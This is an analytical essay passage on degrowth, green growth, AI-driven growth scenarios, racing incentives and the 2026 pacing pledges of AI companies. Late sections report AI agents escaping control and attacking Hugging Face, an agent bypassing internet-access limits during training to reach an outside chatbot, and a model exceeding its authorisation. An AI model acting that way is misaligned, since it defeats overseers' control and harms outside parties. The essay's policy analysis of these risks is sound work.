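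Even carbon dioxide emissions have only partly decoupled from GDP. *World economies' progress in decoupling from CO2 emissions* (Freire-González, Padilla Rosa and Raymond, 2024) studied 164 countries over various periods between 1822 and 2018. It found that the link between GDP per person and emissions per person had weakened, but that across the world higher GDP still went with higher emissions. Only in some high-income countries did higher GDP go with lower emissions. The European Union has done better. *Exploring the driving forces of CO2 emissions in the European Union*, which covers 1990 to 2021, found that most member states ended up with emissions that fell as GDP rose, or rose more slowly than GDP.

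The dispute is mostly about speed. *Pessimism and Optimism in the Debate on Climate Change* summarises the views of pessimists, who accept that a permanent absolute decoupling of emissions is technically possible but think it very unlikely to happen fast enough to meet the goals of the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty in which countries committed to keeping global warming well below 2°C and aiming for 1.5°C.

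In *Is green growth happening?*, Vogel and Hickel (2023) measured how fast emissions fell in high-income countries with growing economies. They studied 36 countries between 2013 and 2019, after the financial crisis and before the pandemic, and counted emissions from making imported goods as well as emissions at home. In 11 countries, GDP grew every year while emissions trended downwards. They then gave each of the 11 a share, proportional to its population, of the carbon dioxide the world can still emit with an even chance of keeping warming within 1.5°C.

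On average, the 11 countries cut emissions by 1.6% a year. To stay within their shares, they would have needed cuts of 30% a year by 2025 and 38% by 2030. At their actual pace, they would take an average of 223 years to cut emissions by 95%, and would emit 27 times their shares in that time. With a looser limit of 1.7°C, they would still have needed to cut emissions more than eight times as fast by 2025.

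The UK came closest to its target, and its figures show how much of the shortfall growth explains:

| UK, change per year | Achieved 2013–19 | Needed by 2025 | Needed by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in emissions | 3.1% | 16% | 22% |
| Fall in emissions per unit of GDP, with growth continuing | 5.3% | 17.4% | 23.9% |

If the British economy had not grown while emissions per unit of GDP fell just as fast, emissions would have dropped by 5.3% a year instead of 3.1%. That is a large improvement, but it closes only about a sixth of the gap to the 16% target. Most of the shortfall comes from the UK's small remaining share.

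Vogel and Hickel would object to this calculation. They argue that a post-growth policy can't be modelled by holding the decoupling rate fixed and lowering GDP, because the policy would target the most polluting activities, such as private jets and SUVs, so emissions per unit of GDP would also fall faster. This is a fair point, but the 2013–19 figures are observations, while the claim that targeted cuts would work much faster rests on scenarios. In one of these, 30 European countries reduce their energy demand by 55% by 2050, with about half of the reduction coming from lower consumption. Vogel and Hickel acknowledge that similar national plans for the UK, France and Germany would still fall short once imports are counted.

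Defenders of green growth read the same data more hopefully. In a 2021 article for the Breakthrough Institute, climate scientist Zeke Hausfather counted 32 countries that had achieved absolute decoupling since 2005, even with emissions from imports included. His count is higher partly because he did not require GDP to rise every year. Green-growth economists also reply that past rates are a poor guide to future ones, since solar panels and batteries became cheap only recently and few governments have tried very strict climate policy for long. Vogel and Hickel answer that power grids and car fleets take time to replace, however cheap the new equipment is. Their data end before much of the recent boom in solar power, so they do not show how fast a determined government could cut emissions.

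Economic growth may add to emissions even in countries that have decoupled the two over the long run. *CO2 emissions and energy technologies in Western Europe* identifies seven such countries, including Germany, Sweden and the UK. In two versions of its statistical model, when GDP per person in these countries grew one percentage point faster, emissions per person grew about 0.6 to 0.7 points faster, slightly less than elsewhere. In two other versions, the estimate was close to zero but very imprecise.

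These data are good evidence that growth makes climate targets harder to reach, and weaker evidence that rich countries must give up growth to reach them. They are not evidence about the danger from AI, because a country's emissions do not measure how carefully its AI companies test their models.

### The arithmetic if AI speeds up growth

At ordinary growth rates, the choice between growth and no growth changes the task by a couple of percentage points a year. Much faster growth would change it beyond recognition. If a country wants to cut its environmental impact by a fraction c each year while its GDP grows by a fraction g, the impact of each unit of GDP has to fall by

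**d = 1 − (1 − c)/(1 + g)**

For a cut of 5% a year and growth of 2%, this is 1 − 0.95/1.02, or about 7%. The last column of the table shows what would happen to total emissions if emissions per unit of GDP fell at the UK's 5.3% a year:

| Growth in GDP per year | Fall in impact per unit of GDP needed to cut impact by 5% | Change in emissions at the UK's pace |
|---|---|---|
| −2% | 3.1% | −7.2% |
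| 0% | 5.0% | −5.3% |
| 2% | 6.9% | −3.4% |
| 20% | 20.8% | +13.6% |
| 30% | 26.9% | +23.1% |

Some forecasts of AI-driven growth are in the last two rows. O'Neill and colleagues plotted several futures for world GDP per person, starting from its long-run growth of 2.07% a year between 1950 and 2024. They took the slower ones from the economist Daron Acemoglu and the bank Goldman Sachs. The faster ones come from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh and from Leopold Aschenbrenner, the co-author of the growth model described earlier. The figures for 2050 follow from the growth rates:

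| Scenario | Growth in GDP per person per year | GDP per person in 2050 compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Past trend | 2.07% | 1.7 times |
| Modest growth (Acemoglu) | 2.19% | 1.7 times |
| Widespread adoption (Goldman Sachs) | 2.74% until 2035, then 2.07% | 1.8 times |
| Baseline AGI (Korinek and Suh) | Rises to 18% by 2045 | About 15 times |
| Intelligence explosion (Aschenbrenner) | 15% in 2027, then 30% | About 490 times |

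O'Neill and colleagues use these scenarios to illustrate what other people have written, and attach no probabilities to them. They say the range is so wide because most AI researchers expect AGI while most economists do not, and because the low estimates cover only what models like GPT-4 could do. The highest scenario will be easy to check, since it puts world growth at 15% in 2027.

Growth of 20% might also be cleaner than past growth. Suppose all of it came from online services that used no extra energy or materials. Impact per unit of GDP would then fall by about 17% a year, because the same impact would be spread over a larger GDP, and the country would need only the ordinary 5% cut on top of that. Growth from robots building factories would not bring that 17% fall. Much therefore depends on what an AI economy would produce, and we cannot determine that from data on past economies.

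*Is Decoupling GDP Growth from Environmental Impact Possible?* uses a model to argue that GDP cannot be decoupled from energy and material use forever. For example, if technology could eventually remove at most 90% of the environmental impact of each unit of GDP, growth of 2% a year would cancel the whole saving in about 116 years by making the economy ten times as large. Growth of 20% a year would do so in less than 13 years.

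O'Neill and colleagues also include a scenario, based on the views of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in which AI kills everyone. In it, GDP follows the baseline AGI path until 2030 and falls to zero in 2031. GDP is the same in both scenarios until the catastrophe, so no one could predict it from growth figures alone.

### Cheaper AI and rising electricity use

O'Neill and colleagues expect the rebound effect to cancel out whatever AI saves through greater efficiency, so they propose capping resource use. The data show both trends they would predict, falling prices and rising electricity use. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked the price of using a model that matches GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a standard multiple-choice test. That price fell from $20 per million tokens (short pieces of text) in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, a drop of more than 99%.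 The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of all electricity. Their use had grown by about 12% a year since 2017, and the report projected that it would reach about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030.

O'Neill and colleagues' own figures suggest the same pattern in hardware. The energy efficiency of leading AI chips doubled about every 23 months between 2016 and 2024, but the total computing power of installed NVIDIA chips doubled about every 10 months between 2019 and 2024. If the efficiency of installed chips had improved as fast as that of the leading ones and their utilisation had stayed constant, their electricity use would have doubled about every 17 months. Total data centre electricity use grew much more slowly because AI chips were only part of the equipment.

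None of this proves a rebound. The size of a rebound is the share of the expected saving that disappears, and calculating the expected saving requires knowing how much people would have used AI if it had not become more efficient. Suppose a chatbot uses 100 units of electricity, and a software update halves the electricity needed for each answer. Users then ask three times as many questions, so the chatbot uses 150 units. The size of the rebound depends on how many questions they would have asked without the update.

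| Use without the update | Electricity without the update | Expected saving | Actual saving | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100 | 50 | −50 | 200% |
| Twice as much | 200 | 100 | 50 | 50% |

In both cases an observer sees efficiency double and electricity use rise by half. In the first case the update caused the rise. In the second, people were discovering the chatbot anyway, and the update prevented a larger rise.

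There are several reasons to think that much of the real increase had other causes. Data centres were growing well before the price of AI collapsed, and they also store files and stream video. AI models became more capable as well as cheaper, so people found more uses for them. The price of a fixed level of ability also matters less if customers keep moving to better models that need more computing power. Prices can also fall because companies compete or sell at a loss, which saves no electricity. Researchers cannot separate these explanations using total electricity use. To measure the rebound, they would need to compare similar customers when only some of them got a price cut.

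Research on AI and the environment has mostly overlooked the rebound effect, in which efficiency gains lead to more consumption. O'Neill and colleagues cite a review in which over 80% of studies described AI's environmental effects as positive, but most of those studies looked at AI as a solution to a specific problem, such as reducing fertiliser use on a farm, and left out its effects on the wider economy. A large rebound would be a strong argument for limiting the energy that AI may use. However, it would support limits on AI alone at least as well as limits on the whole economy, and it would not show whether AI run within those limits was safe.

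### Whether more income still makes people happier

O'Neill and colleagues cite *Enough Is Enough*, a 2013 book that O'Neill co-wrote, to support the claim that extra income does little for people who already have enough. Most of the debate about this claim among psychologists and economists is more recent, and it has gone partly against the claim.

Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 survey responses from people in the United States for *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (2010). They found that people's daily mood improved with income only up to about $75,000 a year, but their ratings of their lives as a whole kept rising above that. For *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (2021), Matthew Killingsworth used a phone app to ask about 33,000 working adults at random moments how they felt, and found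 that mood also kept improving with income.

Kahneman and Killingsworth then examined the data together, with Barbara Mellers as a mediator. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), they concluded that the plateau existed only among the least happy fifth of people, whose mood stopped improving with income above about $100,000. For everyone else, mood kept rising with income within the range they could study. One interpretation is that more money eventually stops relieving the kind of misery that comes from grief or depression.

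In these studies, wellbeing appears to rise with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income brings roughly the same gain. On this curve, moving from $30,000 to $60,000 improves a person's wellbeing as much as moving from $120,000 to $240,000, although the second move takes four times as much money. This strongly favours giving extra money to the poor. Growth can still raise wellbeing in a rich country, because if income grows at a steady 2% a year, wellbeing on this curve rises by the same amount each year, however rich the country already is.

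A better reply for post-growth writers than the plateau is that all these studies compare richer and poorer people at about the same time. Some of the advantage of being rich may come from being richer than others, and that part would not grow if everyone's income doubled. The economist Richard Easterlin argued in the 1970s that this was why people in rich countries did not seem to become happier as their economies grew. Economists still disagree about whether he was right. *Subjective Well-Being and Income* (Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers, 2013) compared countries as well as people and found no income above which the relationship between income and wellbeing weakened. But rich countries also tend to have better government and more social trust, which may explain some of the difference between countries.

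This dispute matters indirectly to AI risk. In Jones's model, the faster the gains from extra income fade, the less extinction risk people should accept for AI-driven growth. But the survey data cannot show how fast those gains would fade in an economy transformed by AI. Respondents answer on a scale with a fixed top, such as 0 to 10, so their answers cannot keep rising forever, and nobody has ever lived in an economy 15 times as rich as today's.

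### How fast AI is improving and which jobs it affects

O'Neill and colleagues warn that society is underestimating AI because people are bad at imagining exponential growth. Their main evidence is data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, on the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long the same tasks take skilled people. Using 32 models released between February 2019 and November 2025, they found that the length of tasks that models could complete 80% of the time doubled every 6.8 months (margin of error 6.0 to 7.8 months).

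AI time horizons have been doubling faster recently. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019 but only 89 days since 2024. Those figures use a 50% success rate, so they are not directly comparable with the seven months that O'Neill and colleagues used, which is based on METR's 80% measure. For the 80% measure, the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gave 4.2 months. Seven months is therefore a reasonable average for the whole period but too long for the latest part of it.

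O'Neill and colleagues say that AI will be over 1,000 times as capable within six years if its capability doubles every seven months. If it doubles every 4.2 months, AI will be more than 100,000 times as capable by the same measure. Both numbers are doubtful, because METR says its current tasks cannot reliably measure lengths above 16 hours, which the best models have already reached. Being able to handle tasks a thousand times as long also doesn't make a model a thousand times better at everything, and O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that the trend may not hold for real-world work.

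The way they selected data weakens their broader claim that AI is growing exponentially "across multiple dimensions". They began with 298 measures, kept the 158 that fitted exponential growth reasonably well and passed some other checks, and presented 12 of those. A measure that had levelled off would not have appeared in the chart. The fastest trend in the chart, in which the model size needed to pass a certain test halves every 3.3 months, is based on only five models. The speed of AI progress is a reason for urgency, but supporters of a pause could use it just as well. It does not show that economic growth is responsible, or that AI would become safe in a post-growth economy.

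O'Neill and colleagues also studied which jobs AI might take, across 417 occupations. They measured job quality with a 2013–2015 survey by the pay-data company Payscale, in which workers said whether they were satisfied and whether their work made the world a better place. They compared these answers with two estimates of exposure to automation, from 2013 and 2023.

| Exposure estimate | Difference in satisfaction and meaning between the least and most exposed jobs | Share of variation explained |
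|---|---|---|
| 2013 (Frey and Osborne) | 17 percentage points lower in the most exposed | 27% |
| 2023 (Eloundou and colleagues) | 5 percentage points higher in the most exposed | 1% |

In 2013 the jobs that seemed easiest to automate were mostly ones people disliked. By 2023 that pattern had almost vanished. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that AI now threatens work that people find meaningful, such as teaching and therapy.

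The evidence that the old pattern has disappeared is convincing, but the evidence for a slight reversal is too weak to rely on. The two estimates also measure different things, so some of the change between 2013 and 2023 may reflect the change of definition. The 2013 estimate is the probability that computers could take over an occupation, while the 2023 estimate is the share of its tasks that AI and related software could help a worker finish in half the time without loss of quality. A teacher who marks essays twice as fast has a highly exposed job by the 2023 measure, and may enjoy it more. The job satisfaction figures predate modern chatbots, so they cannot show what happened to those jobs once AI arrived. The analysis also does not compare different kinds of economy, so it cannot show that a growth economy is the reason AI reaches good jobs.

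### The quality of degrowth research

Critics of degrowth often say that its literature consists mainly of opinion. Their favourite source is a 2024 review by Savin and van den Bergh, in *Reviewing studies of degrowth*. The two economists searched a large academic database for "degrowth" or "postgrowth" in the titles of publications, removed irrelevant ones (the word "post-growth" also turns up in work on crystals), and sorted the remaining 561 by method:

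| Method | Number of studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical model | 9 | 1.6% |
| Model using real data | 8 | 1.4% |
| Quantitative data analysis | 31 | 5.5% |
| Qualitative data analysis, mostly interviews | 23 | 4.1% |
| None of these | 490 | 87% |

They described the last group, almost 90% of the total, as opinions rather than analysis. They also found that many of the data studies used small or unusual samples, that few studies covered the whole economy, and that most of the few studies of public support concluded that degrowth was politically infeasible.

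In *A response to Savin and van den Bergh*, Parrique (2024) argues that the search missed relevant work because many researchers who support degrowth do not put the word in their titles. He quotes Julia Steinberger, who led a project that published 33 papers. About half had data analysis or models, but only two would have qualified. The search also missed a 2020 study that modelled degrowth explicitly and used the word 32 times in seven pages. His other objection is that theory is not the same as opinion, because if it were, Keynes's *General Theory* would be an opinion too.

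Both objections are good, and together they make the 90% figure a poor summary of research on degrowth. A paper without data or equations may still contain a careful argument, as Pueyo's does. But the studies Parrique wants to include mostly measure problems that degrowth is meant to solve, such as how far countries exceed ecological limits. Evidence that a problem exists doesn't show that planned degrowth would solve it. Parrique concedes that a coordinated reduction of production and consumption "has not yet been attempted", so there are few events to study.

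The 2025 review *Post-growth*, by Kallis, Hickel, O'Neill and others in *The Lancet Planetary Health*, is more favourable to the field than Savin and van den Bergh's review. It describes a growing body of computer models that test how an economy could manage without growth, along with research on how to meet people's needs using fewer resources. It also says that important questions remain open, including the politics of moving to such an economy. Neither review offers an independent verdict. Leading advocates of post-growth wrote the 2025 review to explain what the field has learned, whereas Savin and van den Bergh set out to judge the field's methods.

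Vogel, who co-wrote the study of 11 decoupling countries, and Felix Creutzig, who co-wrote Haberl's review, later wrote with O'Neill about the economic alignment problem. Their environmental research is solid, but it does not test the claims they made with him about AI.

Researchers outside the degrowth movement are also sceptical of green growth. According to The Nation's *The Pursuit of Endless Growth Will Only End in Destruction*, almost three quarters of the nearly 800 climate-policy researchers surveyed in 2023 favoured "degrowth or no growth over green growth". This wording makes the result sound more radical than it was, because Lewis King, Ivan Savin and Stefan Drews, who carried out the survey, found that the most popular position was agrowth. Agrowth means choosing policies on their merits and ignoring GDP. Someone who holds this view would accept a strict carbon tax whether the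 economy grew or shrank, and would have no reason to aim for a smaller economy.

Savin and van den Bergh also report from the same survey that degrowth and post-growth views were more popular among researchers in rich countries, particularly in Europe, and had limited support elsewhere. This fits a proposal for only rich countries to shrink their economies, but it also suggests that respondents' surroundings affected their answers. The respondents were climate policy experts giving their views on growth and the environment, so their answers are not evidence about whether a smaller economy would build safer AI.

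## Whether firms and countries can slow down without being overtaken

If a rich country stopped growing, or an AI company slowed down, its rivals might not follow. A LessWrong post argues that this defeats any plan to limit growth, because whoever grows more slowly than everyone else eventually stops mattering. The post gives the example of two ice cream shops that both hope to become chains. One cares only about profit and the other about something else. The profit-seeking shop can afford a second branch sooner, the two branches together pay for a third, and the gap keeps widening.

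The author favours growth, and gives the same answer to people who would limit it to avoid existential risk, which is that the cautious group would become tiny beside the others. Countries could avoid this only by acting together. They could sign an agreement that would take effect once enough of them had joined, and would oblige them to use military force against any economy growing too fast. The author considers this impractical, but thinks it would at least have a chance of working. A commenter replied that a shop that aimed to survive as long as possible might not always want to grow as fast as possible.

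### How far a slower economy falls behind

Suppose that two economies start out equal, and one grows by 3% a year while the other grows by 1%. After t years, the first is larger than the second by a factor of

**(1.03/1.01)^t**

| Years | Faster economy | Slower economy | Ratio | Slower economy's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 50% |
| 50 | 438 | 164 | 2.7 | 27% |
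| 100 | 1,922 | 270 | 7.1 | 12% |
| 200 | 36,936 | 732 | 50 | 2% |

The slower economy still grows, producing 64% more after 50 years than at the start, so its people have lost only their relative position. That loss matters when the two countries want the same scarce thing.

After 50 years, for example, the slower country has to spend 5.3% of its GDP on its armed forces to match a faster country that spends 2%. It also gets a smaller share of raw materials. If both countries buy oil from a fixed supply and spend the same share of their income on it, the slower country's share of the oil falls from half to 27% over the same period.

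A country can fall far behind and still do well. In 1995 Japan's economy was about 70% the size of the US economy at market exchange rates. By 2023 it was about 15%, partly because the yen had fallen. Japan is still rich and still governs itself. But it relies on an American promise to defend it, which the United States would be less able to keep if it had slowed down too.

The same is true of firms. A single ice cream shop can stay open for decades while a chain opens branches in other towns, but the shop is in trouble when the chain opens next door and charges less.

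Degrowth advocates want some overtaking to happen, since they ask only rich countries to shrink and expect poorer ones to keep growing. That is reasonable for living standards, but it is a problem for anyone who wants degrowth to make AI safer. A limit that applied only to rich countries might leave out China, which is one of the two leading AI powers but has a far lower income per person than the United States.

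### A premise that degrowth advocates share

Pueyo also thinks that whoever grows faster comes to make up most of the economy. The LessWrong post concludes that people should avoid falling behind in this competition, while Pueyo concludes that they should change it before it ruins them.

Both could be right. If selection is as strong as they think, one country cannot escape it by slowing down, but keeping up may only postpone the harm. The advice to keep growing also depends on growth continuing to benefit people in the fastest-growing economy. It mostly has so far, but Pueyo's thought experiment gives a reason why advanced AI might end this.

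The objection applies most strongly to Pueyo's remedy, in which customers and public bodies favour more generous firms. If only one country adopted it, foreign firms with lower costs could take its export markets, and its own customers would have to keep choosing the more expensive product. The remedy is much more promising for haircuts than for computer chips, because hairdressers have no foreign competitors.

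### When it pays to race

A country with slower economic growth takes decades to fall far behind. In the example above, the faster economy needs about 35 years to become twice as large as the other. In AI, the length of the tasks that models can complete has recently doubled about every four months, so a company that stopped completely could fall behind by a factor of two in that time.

Whether this is a reason to race depends on the prize. Katja Grace, who had disagreed with Yudkowsky about economic growth, compares several simple games in *Let’s think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). Two players each decide whether to build something powerful. Building costs 1, and a player who builds alone takes 10 from the other. In the second and third games, building might also destroy everything, which costs each player 10. The table gives the average result for one player, here called Alice:

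| Choices | No risk of disaster | 50% risk if anyone builds | Certain disaster if anyone builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only Alice builds | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| Only her rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |

With no risk, Alice should build whatever her rival does, although both would be better off if neither built. This is the usual picture of an arms race. With certain disaster, she should never build. At 50%, she should do whatever her rival does. More generally, if p is the risk of disaster, building alone brings her

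**9 − 20p**

This is worth doing only if p is below 45%. If her rival will build anyway, building too is better than not building as long as p is below 90%.

Grace made these numbers up, and notes that human extinction is more than ten times as bad as the cost of the research. Suppose instead that each player loses 100 in a disaster, and that the risk is 20%. Alice gets −13 if she builds alone, so she should hold back if her rival does. If her rival builds, she gets −21 by building too and −28 by holding back, so she should build. A sensible player would then say that everyone should slow down but refuse to do it alone.

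This result assumes that a second builder adds no danger. If a second builder raised the risk from 20% to more than 27%, Alice should not build, even if her rival does.

Grace also tried a more detailed model, in which each side divides its effort between safety and making AI more capable. In one example, the rival puts no effort into safety, an unaligned AI has a 7% chance of causing doom, and a company that puts everything into safety has no chance of finishing first. The company's safety work helps the rival half as much as it helps the company. The company should still put everything into safety, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than an even chance of winning with an unsafe AI. Grace says her models probably aren't very good, but they are enough to make her point that a race can look unavoidable when it isn't in anyone's interest.

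Real rivals can also talk to each other. Grace points out that if only fear of China keeps the United States from restricting AI, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both countries restrict it.

### Technologies that people held back

Grace also disputes that people always pursue a valuable technology once they can. She lists about ten fields in which concern about safety or ethics has greatly slowed research or use. Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, adds that decisions to hold back a technology are easy to overlook, because a technology nobody deployed leaves little to study.

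One of Grace's examples is recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1974 some biologists in the field called for a halt to certain experiments because they feared creating new diseases. The next year they met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules. The halt held partly because few laboratories could do the work and many of them depended on public money. It was also short, because most experiments could resume under the new rules. Regulators later relaxed those rules as the work proved safer than people had feared.

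Restraint on human cloning and the genetic modification of babies has lasted longer, even without a binding worldwide treaty. Grace notes that countries have barely pursued either, although she thinks doing so could make them more competitive. When a scientist in China edited the genes of babies, a court there sent him to prison. Moral disapproval has clearly been powerful, but the temptation has also been weak because a government that edited babies' genes would have to wait 20 years for them to grow up, whereas an AI company can profit from a new model within weeks.

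A single regulator can sometimes hold back a technology worldwide for decades, whether or not doing so is wise. According to Grace, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while strep A killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The United States is such a large market for medicines that few companies would develop a vaccine they could not test there. Nobody knows how many lives an earlier vaccine would have saved, but the ban may have been a very serious mistake.

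None of these cases involved a contest for power between states, so weapons are a better comparison for AI. Grace considers the limited spread of nuclear weapons an impressive feat of coordination. Many countries that could build them have chosen not to, partly because inspectors can keep track of uranium and plutonium, and partly because some of these countries have a nuclear-armed ally. Coordination on biological weapons failed. A 1972 treaty banned them but provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme.

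AI is harder to inspect than uranium because software is easy to copy and hide. But training the most capable models takes large data centres full of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. Grace's list is good evidence that people can stop a profitable technology, but weaker evidence that rival powers would give up a decisive advantage when they could not check on each other.

### Promises that depended on rivals

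In 2026 the leading AI companies repeatedly promised to slow down if others did. Anthropic had earlier pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic later offered to slow down if every rival did the same. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, calls this a pledge the company would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse.

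On 28 July employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The frontier means the most capable AI models. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* reported that the first signers included chief executives and chief scientists, and the programmer Simon Willison later put the total at 1,324. The signers wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone (the text is reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

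Amodei did ask for that in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed three steps, each needing more cooperation than the last. First, each company would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as its employees, which Anthropic committed to do whatever its rivals did. Next, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some of this would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because rivals who agree to hold back a product can break competition law. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

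Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* had already proposed a narrower arrangement between companies. If one developer's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, the others would pause related work too, so the company that reported the failure would not be the only one to lose time.

These people wanted to slow only AI, largely so that people could enjoy its benefits safely. None of them were arguing for degrowth. The employees' letter begins by saying that AI could help create a dramatically better future, and Amodei hopes AI will greatly accelerate economic growth.

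Amodei's rivals responded quickly, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, endorsed Amodei's call but said that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would help against criminals who misuse AI, but it would do much less about an AI that escaped control inside the company that built it, as OpenAI's agents had when they attacked Hugging Face.

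Politicians were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and protect American dominance. Both responses were about who would come out ahead, as one would expect from the overtaking objection.

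Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) reported that the two countries planned a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026).

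In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei welcomed the channel with China and wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. But the accord is voluntary, and a company that broke it would face no legal penalty. Better auditing and a hotline might make it easier to check compliance with a later agreement to slow down, though companies would still have a reason to keep racing.

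### What companies did alone

Competition affected the companies' promises more than their conduct. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February, but it also held back its Mythos model from that month until June. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing in October that the delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

OpenAI stopped work more than once. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). In September, an agent got around a restriction on internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused other training of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*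 (September 2026). It also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) said that the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

OpenAI held back while Anthropic, its closest rival, released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models on 9 November. This should not happen if competition always forces companies to keep going. But OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop, because a model that attacks strangers or exceeds its authority can bring lawsuits and regulation, and few businesses would want to buy it.

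Anthropic's next delay is a better test, because Amodei said no incident had prompted it. On 30 November he announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety work, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

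Amodei called the six-week delay substantial, since American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He said he would extend it if safety had not improved enough by January. But ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) also reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks. At twice the speed, a company that lost six full weeks of a year would still make about 1.8 times as much progress as the year before. Anthropic lost less than six weeks of work, because it delayed only one stage of one model.

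Outsiders also have trouble checking that the delay is real. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic's own documents are the only source for both the old date and the new one. In a LessWrong discussion of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and moved on to the next stage as planned. Some evidence against this is that Anthropic had reported a delay of more than a month in an October stock market filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Embedded evaluators could establish whether the delay is real if Anthropic let them publish what they found.

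Investors do not seem to have reacted badly. The company's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy them that day for an unrelated reason. If safety is part of what customers and investors are paying for, a short delay may do a company little harm or even help it.

### Whether stopping alone would help

Amodei still rejects stopping AI development entirely. He writes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. One of the LessWrong commenters defended this position using invented odds, arguing that if development has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic does it quickly, and only a 60% chance when anyone else does, leaving the race would be a mistake.

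The calculation leaves out Anthropic's effect on other companies. If Anthropic has an even chance of finishing first, the overall chance of a good outcome is 70% with it in the race and 60% without it. But if its presence makes every company hurry, and this lowers both of the commenter's figures by more than 10 percentage points, a good outcome would be more likely if Anthropic left.

Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a successful and careful company leads others to copy its safety practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz objects that others also copy Anthropic's race towards superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate, so he thinks their spread does not make up for the additional racing. The disagreement depends largely on how much of OpenAI's speed is due to Anthropic, which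 neither man can measure.

### What a rule for everyone would change

Anthropic's own rules give a rough idea of how much competition matters. According to Tech Trenches, the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. It wants Congress to make every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days. It would therefore accept a wait four to six times as long if its American rivals had to do the same.

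A law of this kind would delay all the American companies by the same amount of time, so their order would stay roughly the same, which would suit whoever was ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race. He does not think AI companies should police themselves. He objects to who writes the rules, and his objection would apply even if Amodei had the right pace in mind.

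Foreign companies would be a greater difficulty, because a wait required for every model would add a new delay each time. Suppose each generation of models takes six months to build, and a law adds three months to every generation in the United States but not in China. If American companies start 12 months ahead, Chinese companies catch up after three years. With a six-month lead, it takes 18 months. This is close to the worst case, since American companies could keep working with their older models during the wait.

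Amodei proposes to keep restricting exports to China while seeking an agreement with it. The restrictions could preserve the American lead while American companies slow down alone, but they also give some support to the complaint in the Global Times. China has little reason to accept a slowdown that would keep it in second place, so the restrictions may make an agreement harder to reach.

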